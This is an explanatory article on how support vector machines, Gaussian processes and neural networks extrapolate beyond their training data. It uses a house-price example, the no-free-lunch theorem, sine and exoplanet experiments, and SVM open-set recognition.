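# How Neural Networks, Gaussian Processes and Support Vector Machines Behave Outside Their Training Data

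## What does it mean for a model to go beyond its training data?

In supervised learning, a computer works out a rule from examples, each of which pairs an input with its correct output. A learning algorithm adjusts the settings of a function, called the model, until its outputs on the examples are close to the correct ones. People then run the model on inputs whose correct outputs they don't have. Some of these inputs resemble the examples and others do not, but the model returns an answer for all of them. Predicting what that answer will be, and how good it will be, is an old problem in statistics, and it is harder for models whose workings are difficult to interpret.

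Suppose an estate agency fits a model of house prices to 1,000 past sales. The only input is floor area, and every home in the sample measured between 50 and 150 square metres. A customer then wants a price for a home of 400 square metres.

The training distribution is the probability distribution that produced the training inputs. In this example, it is the pattern of sizes among the homes the agency sells, perhaps with many near 80 square metres and few near 150. Its support is the set of inputs it can produce, say those from 50 to 150 square metres. A home of 97 square metres from the same stream of sales is in-distribution, even if the sample contained no home of that size. Inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different distribution. If the agency opens an office in a suburb where most homes measure 120 to 150 square metres, the new inputs are OOD, although each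 lies within the old support. Extrapolation is prediction at an input outside the support, such as the home of 400 square metres, and is the strictest case of OOD prediction.

Both cases are examples of covariate shift, provided that the link between size and price holds. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same. That relation can also change. If interest rates jump and a home of 100 square metres now sells for €250,000 instead of €300,000, the old model will be wrong even if the inputs look exactly as before.

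### Three families of model

A support vector machine classifies a new input by a weighted vote of training examples. Suppose the question is whether a home will sell for more than €300,000. Each past sale counts as a yes or no vote according to its own price, and sales of homes more similar to the new one count for more. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), measures this similarity. The total is f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b, where yᵢ is +1 or −1 for the vote of example i, αᵢ is a weight learned in training, and b is a constant called the bias term. The answer is yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. Training usually leaves many of the weights at zero. The examples with non-zero weights are called support vectors, a term unrelated to the support of a distribution. A variant predicts numbers instead of classes.

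A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any data, it assigns probability to possible curves linking size to price, and a kernel sets how closely the prices at two sizes should move together. Conditioning on the 1,000 sales then shifts probability towards curves that pass near the observed prices. The prediction for 97 square metres is also a distribution, perhaps with a mean of €290,000 and a standard deviation of €15,000. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, points out that this Bayesian updating is the same procedure whether the new input lies among the data or beyond them.

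A neural network passes the input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function called the activation. The most common activation is ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided regions and follows a single linear formula plus a constant within each. For the house model, the graph of price against size is a chain of straight segments.

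All three kinds of model have a reputation as black boxes. Anyone who has the model can write out its function in full, but the function explains little. For a support vector machine, it may be a sum over thousands of training examples, with no term that stands for size or age or location. A Gaussian process's assumptions are easier to see, in the kernel, but each prediction uses all the training examples at once, through a table that compares every example with every other (a million entries for 1,000 sales). A neural network can have billions of weights, and a single weight seldom means anything by itself. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, attribute this difficulty to the automatic way in which such models learn, through complicated mathematical procedures. The difficulty matters when the inputs have dozens or thousands of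 features. With only one, it matters little, because the agency can plot price against size and look at the curve.

### What counts as outside

The home of 400 square metres is outside the data under every sensible definition. With more features, whether a point is outside the data can depend on the definition.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines going beyond the training data as leaving the support of the training distribution, the region where its density is positive. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) likewise refers to regions where the training density is zero. This definition is precise, but the support can't be observed directly. If the largest home in the sample measured 149 square metres, we have to judge whether the same market could have produced one of 155. Some distributions, including the bell curve,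 also have positive density everywhere, so under a bell curve of house sizes, a home of 400 square metres would be very rare but still inside the support.

If we count low-density points as outside the training data, the answer depends on the units. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) takes roughly this approach, stating that flexible methods do well where the training distribution is dense enough. Suppose the agency's homes are spread evenly from 50 to 150 square metres, so that the density is 0.01 per square metre throughout. If we instead describe each home by the side of a square with the same area, the sides run from about 7.1 to 12.2 metres, and the density per metre is about 0.14 for the smallest homes and 0.24 for the largest. The small homes are now less typical, although no home has changed. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models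 Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a suitable change of coordinates can give each point any desired density, so even a perfect density model cannot determine which points are outliers without further assumptions. The support does not have this problem, because a home that the market cannot produce is impossible in either unit.

The convex hull requires no guesses about the distribution. It is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, or equivalently the smallest convex region that contains them. With one feature, such as home size, it is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. With several features, it can also exclude unusual combinations of values that each occur in the data. Yousefzadeh and Cao give the example of a medical model whose training patients are between 25 and 60 years old, but whose Hispanic training patients are all between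 30 and 40. A Hispanic patient of 50 is outside the hull. However, as *Everything all at once* (2025) notes, regions inside the hull may have little or no support. If the agency had sold only flats of 50 to 80 square metres and houses of 120 to 150, a home of 100 would be inside the hull but outside the support.

### The convex hull in high dimension

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that the convex hull is a poor guide for modern data. They define extrapolation as prediction outside the hull of the sample, and begin with a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As Balestriero and colleagues present it, the probability that a new point falls in the hull of N earlier ones goes to zero as d grows if N is smaller than 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100, that threshold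 is about 11 trillion points.

A volume argument shows why the hull is so small. The hull of N points in a ball always fits inside N smaller balls, each with at most half the radius. In d dimensions, halving the radius leaves 1/2^d of the volume, so a new point drawn uniformly from the ball lands in the hull with probability at most N/2^d. For 100 dimensions and a trillion training points, that is less than one in 10^18. Balestriero and colleagues also state that the probability goes to one once N passes their threshold. This contradicts the volume bound, but the error doesn't weaken their argument, because the number of points needed is even larger than their threshold.

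Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took the features that ResNet18, a standard image network, computes for ImageNet photographs and checked how many test images fell in the hull of about a million training images. The share was 90% using 10 of the 512 feature dimensions, 26% using 20, and 1% using 30. The same happened in a synthetic test where the data had a simple inner structure, with all points along a single bent curve. The share in the hull still fell toward zero as the curve wound through more dimensions. It depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

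The new points are still inside the support. In the theorem, the support is the ball itself, and every new point comes from it. The test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that models must predict outside the hull on high-dimensional data, even when training and test data share one distribution. This also happens in tables with few features. Yousefzadeh and Cao found 52% of held-out records outside the hull in a census dataset on income and 54% in a financial-risk dataset with 23 features. The figure was 15% in a set of veterans' health records, also with 23 features but with 838,860 training records. Yousefzadeh and Cao state that being outside the hull does not make a record OOD. Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion that deployed models "are extrapolating"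 therefore holds in their sense of the word, but does not follow in the stricter sense. They do show that models routinely predict well outside the hull, so membership in the hull cannot be what separates good predictions from bad.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that Balestriero and colleagues had looked for the hull in the wrong space. He compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers to as few as four or eight, with hardly any loss of accuracy, and nearly all test images fell inside the hull in the compressed space. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that this kind of compression can mislead. They used eight standard methods to flatten the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions, and the results wrongly suggested interpolation, even though each corner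 lies outside the hull of the others. Their warning applies less to Bonnasse-Gahot's result, because he fed the compressed numbers back into the classifier and it still worked, so the compression had kept what the classifier uses. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, each about the space it studied.

When Bonnasse-Gahot kept 16 dimensions, about half the test images fell outside the convex hull of the training images. Being inside the hull was an unreliable sign that an image would be classified correctly, but being close to a training image was a much better one.

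### Distance in the model's own features

That result favours a definition based on distance, measured in the model's features (its internal numbers). But this distance only captures differences that the model has learned to represent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs are clearly OOD, and none of the network's labels is right for them. Yet the features of dogs and cats overlapped, because nothing in training had rewarded telling them apart. A detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

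Materials science has examples of the reverse, where inputs that look unfamiliar to people are well covered by the training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, examined a test in which models train on compounds of up to four elements and then predict the properties of compounds with five or more. Others had taken success on this test as evidence of striking generalisation, but about 92% of the test compounds lay in regions of feature space that the training data covered well. When Li and colleagues instead withheld all compounds containing oxygen from training, 87% of these compounds fell outside the covered regions. Predictions for them were close to worthless, while predictions for the other 13% were good.

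Feature distance tracked error in that study, but it has not proved reliable for detecting inputs from outside the training data. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tried 15 detectors that work on a model's features across 264 combinations of material property, network and excluded group. The best detector's average score was 0.531. The choice of groups, which Yu and colleagues defined by chemistry or crystal shape, may partly explain this result. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's error was no larger on the excluded group than on materials from the groups it was trained on. Feature distance depends on the model, so it is better evidence of how the model will behave than of where an input came from.

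### Knowing the output and knowing that it is right

The agency can run its model to find out what price it gives for 400 square metres. Suppose the answer is €1.1 million. If the model is a neural network, nothing about that number marks it as less reliable than a price for 97 square metres, since the network performs the same operation in both cases, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) observes. Running the model shows its output for one input, but not what it does over a whole region or whether €1.1 million is a good price.

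Running a model on every possible input is feasible only for tiny problems. If floor area is the only feature, 350 runs cover every whole number of square metres from 151 to 500. With 23 features, as in the financial-risk data, ten values for each make 10^23 combinations, and a computer that ran the model a billion times a second would need about three million years. Describing the outputs over such a large region in advance requires another method, such as a theorem about that kind of model, a pattern in test results that also holds for untested inputs, or an understanding of what the model's internal parts do.

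Whether the model's outputs are right depends on actual house prices. Xu and colleagues write f for the trained model and g for the true relation between inputs and correct outputs. They define the extrapolation error as the average penalty for the gap between f(x) and g(x), over inputs x from outside the support. The agency has f and can study it directly, but it has no data on g beyond 150 square metres. A proof about f alone can therefore cover every possible input without any knowledge of the housing market. But a bound on the extrapolation error needs some assumption about g, because many different relations agree on the sample and differ beyond it.

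A model can be predictable outside its training data without being accurate there, or the reverse. A rule that returns the average training price, say €270,000, for any home above 150 square metres is predictable but will badly underprice a large villa. A network might price villas well for reasons that nobody could have stated in advance, and the agency would learn this only after some villas had sold.

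## Do the training data settle what is right beyond them?

The estate agency has 1,000 sales of homes between 50 and 150 square metres. Whether those sales settle the right price for a home of 400 square metres is one case of a problem that philosophers have argued over since the eighteenth century. In his 1748 chapter *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, David Hume asked why, when bread has nourished us before, we expect similar bread to do so again. He argued that the step from past loaves to the next one assumes that "the future will be conformable to the past", and that we have no argument for this assumption. Logic can't establish it, because we can imagine without contradiction that the course of nature will change, and experience can't either, because every argument from experience already assumes it.

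This question is the problem of induction. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* sorts many of the replies by which half of the argument against induction they attack. Some philosophers hold, for instance, that pure reasoning can show the conclusion of an inductive inference to be at least probable. A significant number of others accept that the problem has no solution.

Hume's argument applies to a home of 97 square metres as much as to one of 400. For the smaller home, though, the agency can estimate the model's error by assuming only that future sales will come from the same distribution as past ones. It can set aside 200 of its sales, fit the model to the other 800 and measure the error on the 200. If the assumption holds, the result is a fair estimate of the error on new homes between 50 and 150 square metres. The agency can't do the same for 400 square metres because it has no sale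 of that size to set aside.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a mathematical result related to Hume's argument, which became known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl will be tasty from whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls. After the person has tried six of them, there are still four possible ways to label the other two as tasty or not. Whatever a learning algorithm predicts for those two, it is right about both under one of the four labellings, right about one under two, and wrong about both under the last, so its average error across the four is one half.

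Every algorithm has this average, including one that ignores the data and one that picks the rule with the worst record on held-out examples. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that for every world in which a classifier does well, there is an inverse world in which it does badly, and the two cancel. The theorem concerns inputs that are missing from the sample, whether or not they lie inside the support. Taken at face value, it would rule out predicting the price of a 97-square-metre home if the agency had never sold one of exactly that size.

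The standard reply is that the average gives equal weight to every possible labelling. If all labellings are equally likely, the six bowls carry no information about the other two, so the theorem's assumption rules out learning from the start. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". In such a universe, the prices of homes of 96 and 98 square metres would have no bearing on the price of one of 97. Without equal weights, some algorithms can do better on average than others. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for a general replacement for them, a bias towards targets that have a short description. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, their algorithm with this bias performs well on every problem with enough structure to compress.

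Wolpert held that anyone who uses a particular algorithm must show that the real world favours it. He did not claim that all algorithms do equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he likewise needed to justify the equal weights, but never did. Without the equal weights, the weaker result is that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Each such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias that suits some situations and not others. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes a similar point with a formula in which performance on new inputs depends on how well the algorithm is aligned with the actual probabilities of the different targets.

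So the theorem is a weak reason to doubt predictions inside the range of the data, where a mild assumption is enough to avoid its conclusion. The same assumption constrains prices much less outside that range. Suppose the agency assumes that each extra square metre changes a home's price by at most €5,000. Ignoring random variation between sales, a home of 97 square metres must then cost within €5,000 of one of 96, but a home of 400 square metres could cost up to €1.25 million more or less than one of 150.

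### Two candidates that nearly agree

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) gives a result that holds even under such assumptions. It requires only two candidate functions, which can both be smooth and simple.

Call the range of inputs that the training data cover the window. Suppose that the true function is one of two known candidates, P₁ and P₂. Each training example consists of an input from the window and an output, which equals the true function at that input plus random noise. A test is any procedure that takes the examples and names one of the candidates. It might compare how well each candidate fits the examples. It might also use cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the sample and scores the candidates on that part. Aguilar and colleagues' Proposition 1 limits how often any test can be right:

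worst-case probability of a correct answer ≤ Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

Here n is the number of examples, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a bell curve. The typical gap between the candidates on the window, measured as the root mean square of P₁(x) − P₂(x) over the training distribution, is at most ε. Aguilar and colleagues call such candidates observationally equivalent. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. It equals 0.5 at z = 0 and approaches 1 as z grows. The bound applies to the test's success rate when the truth is the candidate it handles less well, because a test that always named P₁ would be right every time P₁ was true.

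With n = 100 examples, a gap of ε = 0.01 and noise of σ = 0.1, √n · ε / 2σ is 10 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.5, and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69. The best possible test is therefore right at most about 69% of the time in its worse case, against 50% for a coin toss. With 10,000 examples the same formula gives Φ(5), which is so close to 1 that the limit has almost no effect.

The formula comes from a geometric argument. The n outputs form a single point in n-dimensional space. Each candidate also predicts a point, and the distance S between the two predicted points is typically about √n · ε. The best test picks whichever predicted point is closer to the observed one. It fails when noise pushes the observed point more than halfway towards the wrong candidate, a distance of S/2. Since the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the test succeeds with probability Φ(S/2σ). Averaging this probability over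 the random choice of inputs can't raise it above the bound. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the technique is classical in statistics, and their contribution is to apply it to extrapolation.

The proposition covers only the window, but it matters for extrapolation because two functions that agree there, nearly or even exactly, can differ by any amount elsewhere. Suppose one price curve rises by €3,000 per square metre at every size, and another matches it up to 150 square metres and then stays flat. The gap ε is zero, so no test can tell the curves apart better than a coin toss, even with a billion sales from the window. At 400 square metres the two prices differ by €750,000.

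The proposition and the no-free-lunch theorem describe obstacles that need different remedies, as Aguilar and colleagues point out. Assuming that the target is smooth or simple gets around the no-free-lunch theorem, but the proposition still holds if both candidates satisfy that assumption. Collecting data from slightly beyond the window can distinguish the two candidates, but it doesn't help if outputs at different inputs are unrelated.

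### A sine wave and its polynomial double

Aguilar and colleagues' main example compares sin x with the polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880. These are the first five terms of the sine's Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point by adding up powers of x. Between −π and π, the typical gap between them is 0.0016. Past π the polynomial climbs steeply, reaching about 796 at 3π, where the sine is 0. Both functions are smooth and have short formulas, so a general preference for smoothness or simplicity does not exclude either.

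In one experiment, a neural network with five hidden layers was trained on 128 noise-free values of sin x between −π and π, then tested between π and 3π. Error was measured as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so a model that always output zero would score 100%. The network's error was 0.3% inside the training window and 155.9% beyond it. An identical network trained on sin x and cos x, called Fourier features, instead of x had an error of 0.3% both inside and outside the window. These features repeat every 2π, so each test point has the same features as some point in the training window, and extrapolation in x becomes interpolation in the features.

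One of the two features is the correct answer, so the network has little to learn. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of features can determine what a network predicts outside the training window, but it is no evidence that a network could find the right features on its own.

Aguilar and colleagues repeated the test with two pretrained models, without changing the models' weights. TabPFN predicts missing values in tables, and TimesFM forecasts time series. The table shows the errors between π and 3π for models given data from the sine.

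| Model | Error with x alone | Error with sin x and cos x |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained from scratch | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

TimesFM did far better than the others without the features. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values from the polynomial instead of the sine, it still continued them as a wave. Its forecasts were within 9.5% of the sine and 99.8% off the polynomial that had produced the data. Its success on the sine therefore came from an existing bias towards waves, which also made it wrong about the polynomial.

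SINDy, a form of regression that looks for a short formula, had the opposite bias here because it built its formulas from powers of x up to the ninth. It extrapolated the polynomial with an error of 0.0%. When trained on the sine, it fitted the training window just as well but had an error above 9,999% outside it. The raw network had no suitable bias for either function, and its error was about 100% when the researchers trained and scored it on the polynomial.

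### Planets beyond half an astronomical unit

The same thing happened with real measurements. Aguilar and colleagues predicted how long planets in NASA's Exoplanet Archive take to orbit their stars, using each planet's distance from its star and the star's mass. They trained on 1,881 planets closer than 0.5 astronomical units to their stars (half the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and tested on 481 planets between 0.5 and 20 units away.

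By Kepler's third law, a planet's period is proportional to its distance to the power 1.5, divided by the square root of the star's mass. Taking logarithms of all three quantities makes this formula linear. Ordinary linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 4.2% on the nearby planets and 3.8% on the distant ones, and it recovered the exponents as 1.493 and −0.493. A neural network trained on the untransformed numbers had an error of 6.9% on the nearby planets and 79.0% on the distant ones.

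A network that received the logarithms did almost as well as the regression on nearby planets, with an error of 4.4%, but its error on the distant ones was 60.9%. It had the right features, but nothing made its predictions continue in a straight line, whereas the regression can only represent linear formulas. Someone with data on only the nearby planets would have had little reason to choose one model over the other, because their errors there differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

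### How far the argument reaches

The sine experiment illustrates the proposition but is not a case of it, because there was no noise, so σ was zero and the bound had no force. As Aguilar and colleagues say, someone who knew that the truth was one of the two functions could have identified it from the 128 points. The network failed because training selected from all the functions it could represent, not just those two, and many of them fit the 128 points closely. If the data had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the proposition would apply, and the bound for these two functions and 128 examples would be about 54%.

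Data from just past the boundary can also help in choosing a model. Aguilar and colleagues generated 200 slightly noisy values of the sine function between −π and 0 and fitted them by linear regression with four sets of features: Fourier features, powers of x up to the seventh, powers up to the ninth, and x alone. Cross-validation within that interval chose the Fourier features in 244 of 300 trials and one of the polynomials in the other 56. When the researchers instead scored the fits on 100 points between 0 and π, they chose the Fourier features every time.

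That extra strip was as wide as the training window. The advantage shrank with narrower strips, and the narrowest strip that beat cross-validation was about 5% of the window's width. Extra data of this kind also move the boundary outward but don't remove it. If the agency buys records of homes up to 200 square metres, it can reject a curve that goes flat at 150, but not one that goes flat at 200.

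Good features are not enough either. The network with logarithms was the wrong kind of model for the planets. A model can also have too few examples, even if the features turn all extrapolation into interpolation. In an artificial problem where the output depended on all the inputs jointly, Aguilar and colleagues found that the number of examples needed was roughly four to the power of the number of inputs, or about 65,000 for eight inputs.

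We also can't tell from the fit inside the window whether the features are right. In a two-input version of the artificial problem, features with a frequency 10% too low had a typical error of 0.004 inside the window, lower than the 0.008 of the exact features. Outside the window, their error rose to 0.258, while the exact features' error stayed at 0.008.

### Where the assumption comes from

A trained model's output at a new input depends on the training data and on the method's inductive bias: its features, the functions it can represent, the training procedure and any pretraining. To judge whether the output for 400 square metres is right, the agency also needs an assumption it can't get from its 1,000 sales.

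Each inductive inference needs some assumption, but it can be a local one about the subject at hand rather than a general principle such as the uniformity of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who reject the idea that all inductive inferences share one premise. They argue that many standard learning methods already rely on local assumptions. Bayesian learning, for example, needs a prior, the initial probabilities of the possible answers, and its guarantees are relative to that choice. This does not refute Hume, since local assumptions also need support, which will rest on further assumptions. But it makes the demand for justification specific enough to investigate.

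Astronomers can justify expecting Kepler's law to hold at 5 astronomical units without relying on the 1,881 planets in the training set, because the law follows from a theory of gravity that they have tested in many other ways. The agency has no comparable theory of villa prices. It might assume that the price per square metre stays the same above 150 square metres, and it could check that assumption against another firm's sales of large homes. But those sales would be new data from outside the window, and they would leave the same question open for homes larger than any the other firm had sold.

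## What does a support vector machine do far from its data?

The agency's sales can't settle what a home of 400 square metres is worth, but the agency can still work out what its model will output for one. For a support vector machine, this takes only a short calculation from the weighted vote whose sign gives the answer:

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b

The weights, the labels and the bias term b are fixed after training. Only the kernel values k(xᵢ, x) depend on the new input x, so behaviour far from the data depends on how the kernel changes as x moves away from the training points.

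### Kernels that grow and kernels that fade

The linear kernel multiplies two inputs feature by feature and adds up the products. With this kernel, f(x) reduces to w·x + b, where w is a fixed list of coefficients. The boundary between the classes is a flat plane with an unbounded region for each class on either side, and the magnitude of f grows in proportion to the distance from the plane.

With the polynomial kernel, (x·x′ + 1)^d, f is a polynomial in the distance travelled along any straight line leading away from the data, and the term with the highest power eventually determines its sign. The predicted class can differ from one direction to another, and the magnitude of f usually grows without limit.

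The RBF kernel, exp(−γ·distance²), instead shrinks toward zero as distance grows, at a rate set by γ. With γ = 1, the similarity of two inputs is 0.37 at a distance of 1, about 0.018 at 2, and about one ten-millionth at 4. Far from all the support vectors, every term in the sum approaches zero, so f(x) approaches b. Predictions from support vector regression also approach b, much as a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean.

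### The sign of the bias term

Mendes Júnior (2018) states the consequence as a theorem in *Open-set recognition for different classifiers*. With an RBF kernel, the region the machine labels positive is bounded, meaning it fits inside a ball of finite size, if and only if b is negative.

To prove it, let A be the sum of the weights αᵢ, and take any x that is farther than R from every support vector. Each kernel value is then below exp(−γR²), so the sum in f(x) lies between −A·exp(−γR²) and +A·exp(−γR²). Once R exceeds √(ln(A/|b|)/γ), the sum is smaller in magnitude than b, so f(x) has the same sign as b. If b is negative, every positive point lies within R of some support vector, so the positive region is bounded. If b is positive, every point farther than R from all support vectors is positive, so the positive region is unbounded.

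For any b other than 0, exactly one of the two classes has a bounded region, and the SVM assigns every point outside it to the other class. The proof does not cover b = 0, where the sign depends on how the sum approaches zero and the positive region may or may not be bounded.

### Three points on a line

Suppose there is one input feature and three training examples, a positive one at 0 and negative ones at −2 and 2. Take an RBF kernel with γ = 1 and a hard margin, which means that f must be at least 1 at every positive example and at most −1 at every negative one. Ordinary training also makes the weights of the two classes add up to the same total. If the point at 0 has weight a and the outer points have weight c each, the conditions are:

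- a = 2c
- a − 2c·e⁻⁴ + b = 1 (at the point 0)
- a·e⁻⁴ − c·(1 + e⁻¹⁶) + b = −1 (at the points −2 and 2)

The solution is a ≈ 1.367, c ≈ 0.683 and b ≈ −0.342. The positive region runs from about −0.94 to 0.94, and every other point on the line is negative. The table compares this machine with one that uses a polynomial kernel with d = 2, for which f(x) = 1 − x²/2.

| x | f(x), RBF kernel | f(x), polynomial kernel |
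|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.354 | −7 |
| 10 | −0.342 | −49 |
| 100 | −0.342 | −4,999 |

The polynomial machine has a bias term of +1, but it classifies points far from its data as negative. The theorem doesn't apply to this machine because its kernel doesn't decay to zero with distance.

If we swap the labels, so that the outer points are positive, b becomes +0.342 and every remote point changes from negative to positive. Remote points still get the outer pair's label, mainly because that class has two examples and the other has one. When all the training points are far apart compared with the kernel's width, b is close to (n₊ − n₋)/(n₊ + n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With the original labels, this is −1/3. Moving the lone positive point from 0 to 6 leaves b at about −1/3, so a point at 1,000 is classified as negative although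 its nearest training example is positive. With a wider kernel, b also depends on how the points are arranged.

The agency's machine, which predicts whether a home will sell for more than €300,000, has the same problem. If it uses an RBF kernel that fades over about 10 square metres, a 400-square-metre home and a 5-square-metre home are both so far from the sample that f is practically b for each. The machine therefore gives both homes the same answer, which is almost certainly wrong for one of them.

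### Probabilities that settle at a constant

Software often converts f into a probability with Platt scaling, which sets P(positive) = 1/(1 + exp(A′f + B′)). It fits the constants A′ and B′ to the labels of training examples, usually ones held out while f was being learned. With an RBF kernel, f tends to b far from the data, so the probability tends to 1/(1 + exp(A′b + B′)) for every remote input. With a linear or polynomial kernel, f usually grows without limit in magnitude and the probability goes to 0 or 1, so the machine appears most certain far from the training data.

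The constant for the RBF kernel can also imply high confidence. Mendes Júnior trained support vector machines on an artificial three-class dataset and combined their probabilities in the standard way. Every remote point received a probability of about 0.876 for its most likely class. Some points close to the training data, where classes meet, received lower probabilities. Rejecting predictions with a probability below 0.8 would therefore have discarded some familiar inputs and kept all the remote ones.

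Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014), in *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion*, trace this weakness to Platt scaling, which assumes that every score comes from a class seen in training. Evidence against the known negatives therefore counts as evidence for the positive class. On images of handwritten digits, a support vector machine with Platt probabilities was about 98% accurate when trained on all ten digits. When Jain and colleagues trained it on only the digits 0 to 5 and tested it on all ten, its accuracy fell sharply, even though it could reject inputs it gave low probabilities.

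### Measuring the risk of the unknown

In open-set recognition, some test inputs belong to classes that were absent from training, and the correct output for them is "unknown". A common approach is to train one support vector machine per known class, with that class as positive and all the others as negative, and to output "unknown" if no machine gives a positive answer. This works for inputs far from the training data only if every machine's positive region is bounded.

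*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defines a measure of the danger called open space risk. Open space is the part of the input space that lies more than a chosen distance from every training example. The open space risk of a class is the share of its labelled region that lies in open space. For the three points, with a distance of 1 and inputs from −100 to 100, the lone point's region has no open space risk, because all of it lies within 1 of the point. The pair's region has a risk of about 98%.

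Ordinary training often happens to give b the right sign, which is negative. In Mendes Júnior's tests on seven datasets, between 95.7% and 99.7% of the machines trained to separate one class from all the others had a negative b. When he trained a machine for each pair of classes, only 40% to 57% did. He attributes this to the way examples of many other classes tend to surround those of a single class. On the artificial dataset with three classes, b was −0.832 and −0.86 for two compact classes but +0.594 for a third, shaped like a ring around them, so the classifier assigned every remote point to the ring.

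Even if each machine independently had only a 2% chance of a positive b, about 22% of twelve-class systems would contain at least one unbounded region.

### Ways to close the region

One-class machines learn from examples of a single class. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) describes two versions. The one-class support vector machine separates the examples from the origin of the kernel's feature space by the widest possible margin, and support vector data description encloses them in the smallest possible sphere. With an RBF kernel, both produce bounded regions. But because they never use the other classes, they are poor at telling known classes apart, and their regions tend to fit the training examples too tightly.

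The 1-vs-Set machine adds a second plane parallel to the ordinary linear boundary and accepts only inputs that lie between the two. This excludes much of the space that the linear boundary alone would accept, but as Geng and colleagues point out, the slab between the planes is still unbounded.

*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* introduced compact abating probability models, in which the probability of belonging to a class falls as an input moves away from known data. Rejecting inputs whose probability is below a threshold then leaves a finite region of accepted inputs. The same paper proposed the W-SVM, which applies two such tests. A one-class SVM first rejects any input whose probability is below 0.001. An SVM trained on all the classes then scores the remaining inputs, using a statistical model of unusually high and low scores, and rejects those below a second threshold.

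The recommended second threshold is half the problem's "openness", which depends on how many classes appear in training and in testing. With six training classes and ten test classes, openness is 1 − √(12/16), or about 0.134, so the threshold is about 0.067. Geng and colleagues object that people usually don't know in advance how many classes will appear, and that one threshold may not suit every class.

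Bendale and Boult prove that any sum of such fading models, with non-negative weights, has a threshold at which the open space risk is zero. They warn that the model may generalise little or not at all at that threshold. They also note that neither rejecting inputs near the boundary of a linear machine nor setting a threshold on a neural network's outputs limits the risk.

Ordinary training minimises a quantity that falls as the margin widens and rises with errors. Mendes Júnior's own remedy, the specialised support vector machine, adds the term λb to this quantity, where λ is a positive number, so that training also pushes b down directly. The only change to the conditions on the weights is that the positive examples' weights must now sum to λ more than the negative examples' weights.

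In the three-point example with the outer pair positive, setting λ = 2 changes b from +0.342 to about −0.341. f is still exactly 1, −1 and 1 at the three training points, but the positive region now ends about 1.17 beyond each outer point. Mendes Júnior proves that some λ makes b negative under mild conditions on the kernel and the penalty for errors. He has no proof that a λ chosen on part of the data will still work on all of it, though it always did in his experiments.

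### How well the repairs worked

Mendes Júnior compared the specialised machine with seven other methods on seven datasets of images, letters, sign language, chess positions and network intrusions. He trained each method on 3, 6, 9 or 12 classes, and drew the classes at random ten times for each number and dataset, which makes 280 paired trials. The remaining classes appeared only in testing. One of his main scores was the harmonic mean of accuracy on known classes and accuracy on unknown ones, which is zero for a method that never rejects anything.

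When he tuned every method on known classes only, the specialised machine did better on this score than all seven other methods (p < 0.0001 for each). That comparison was unfair to Jain and colleagues' method, the PI-SVM, which needs tuning with some classes held out as stand-ins for unknown ones. When he tuned every method that way, the PI-SVM came closest to the specialised machine, which was significantly better on four of six overall measures but not on the harmonic mean (p = 0.26).

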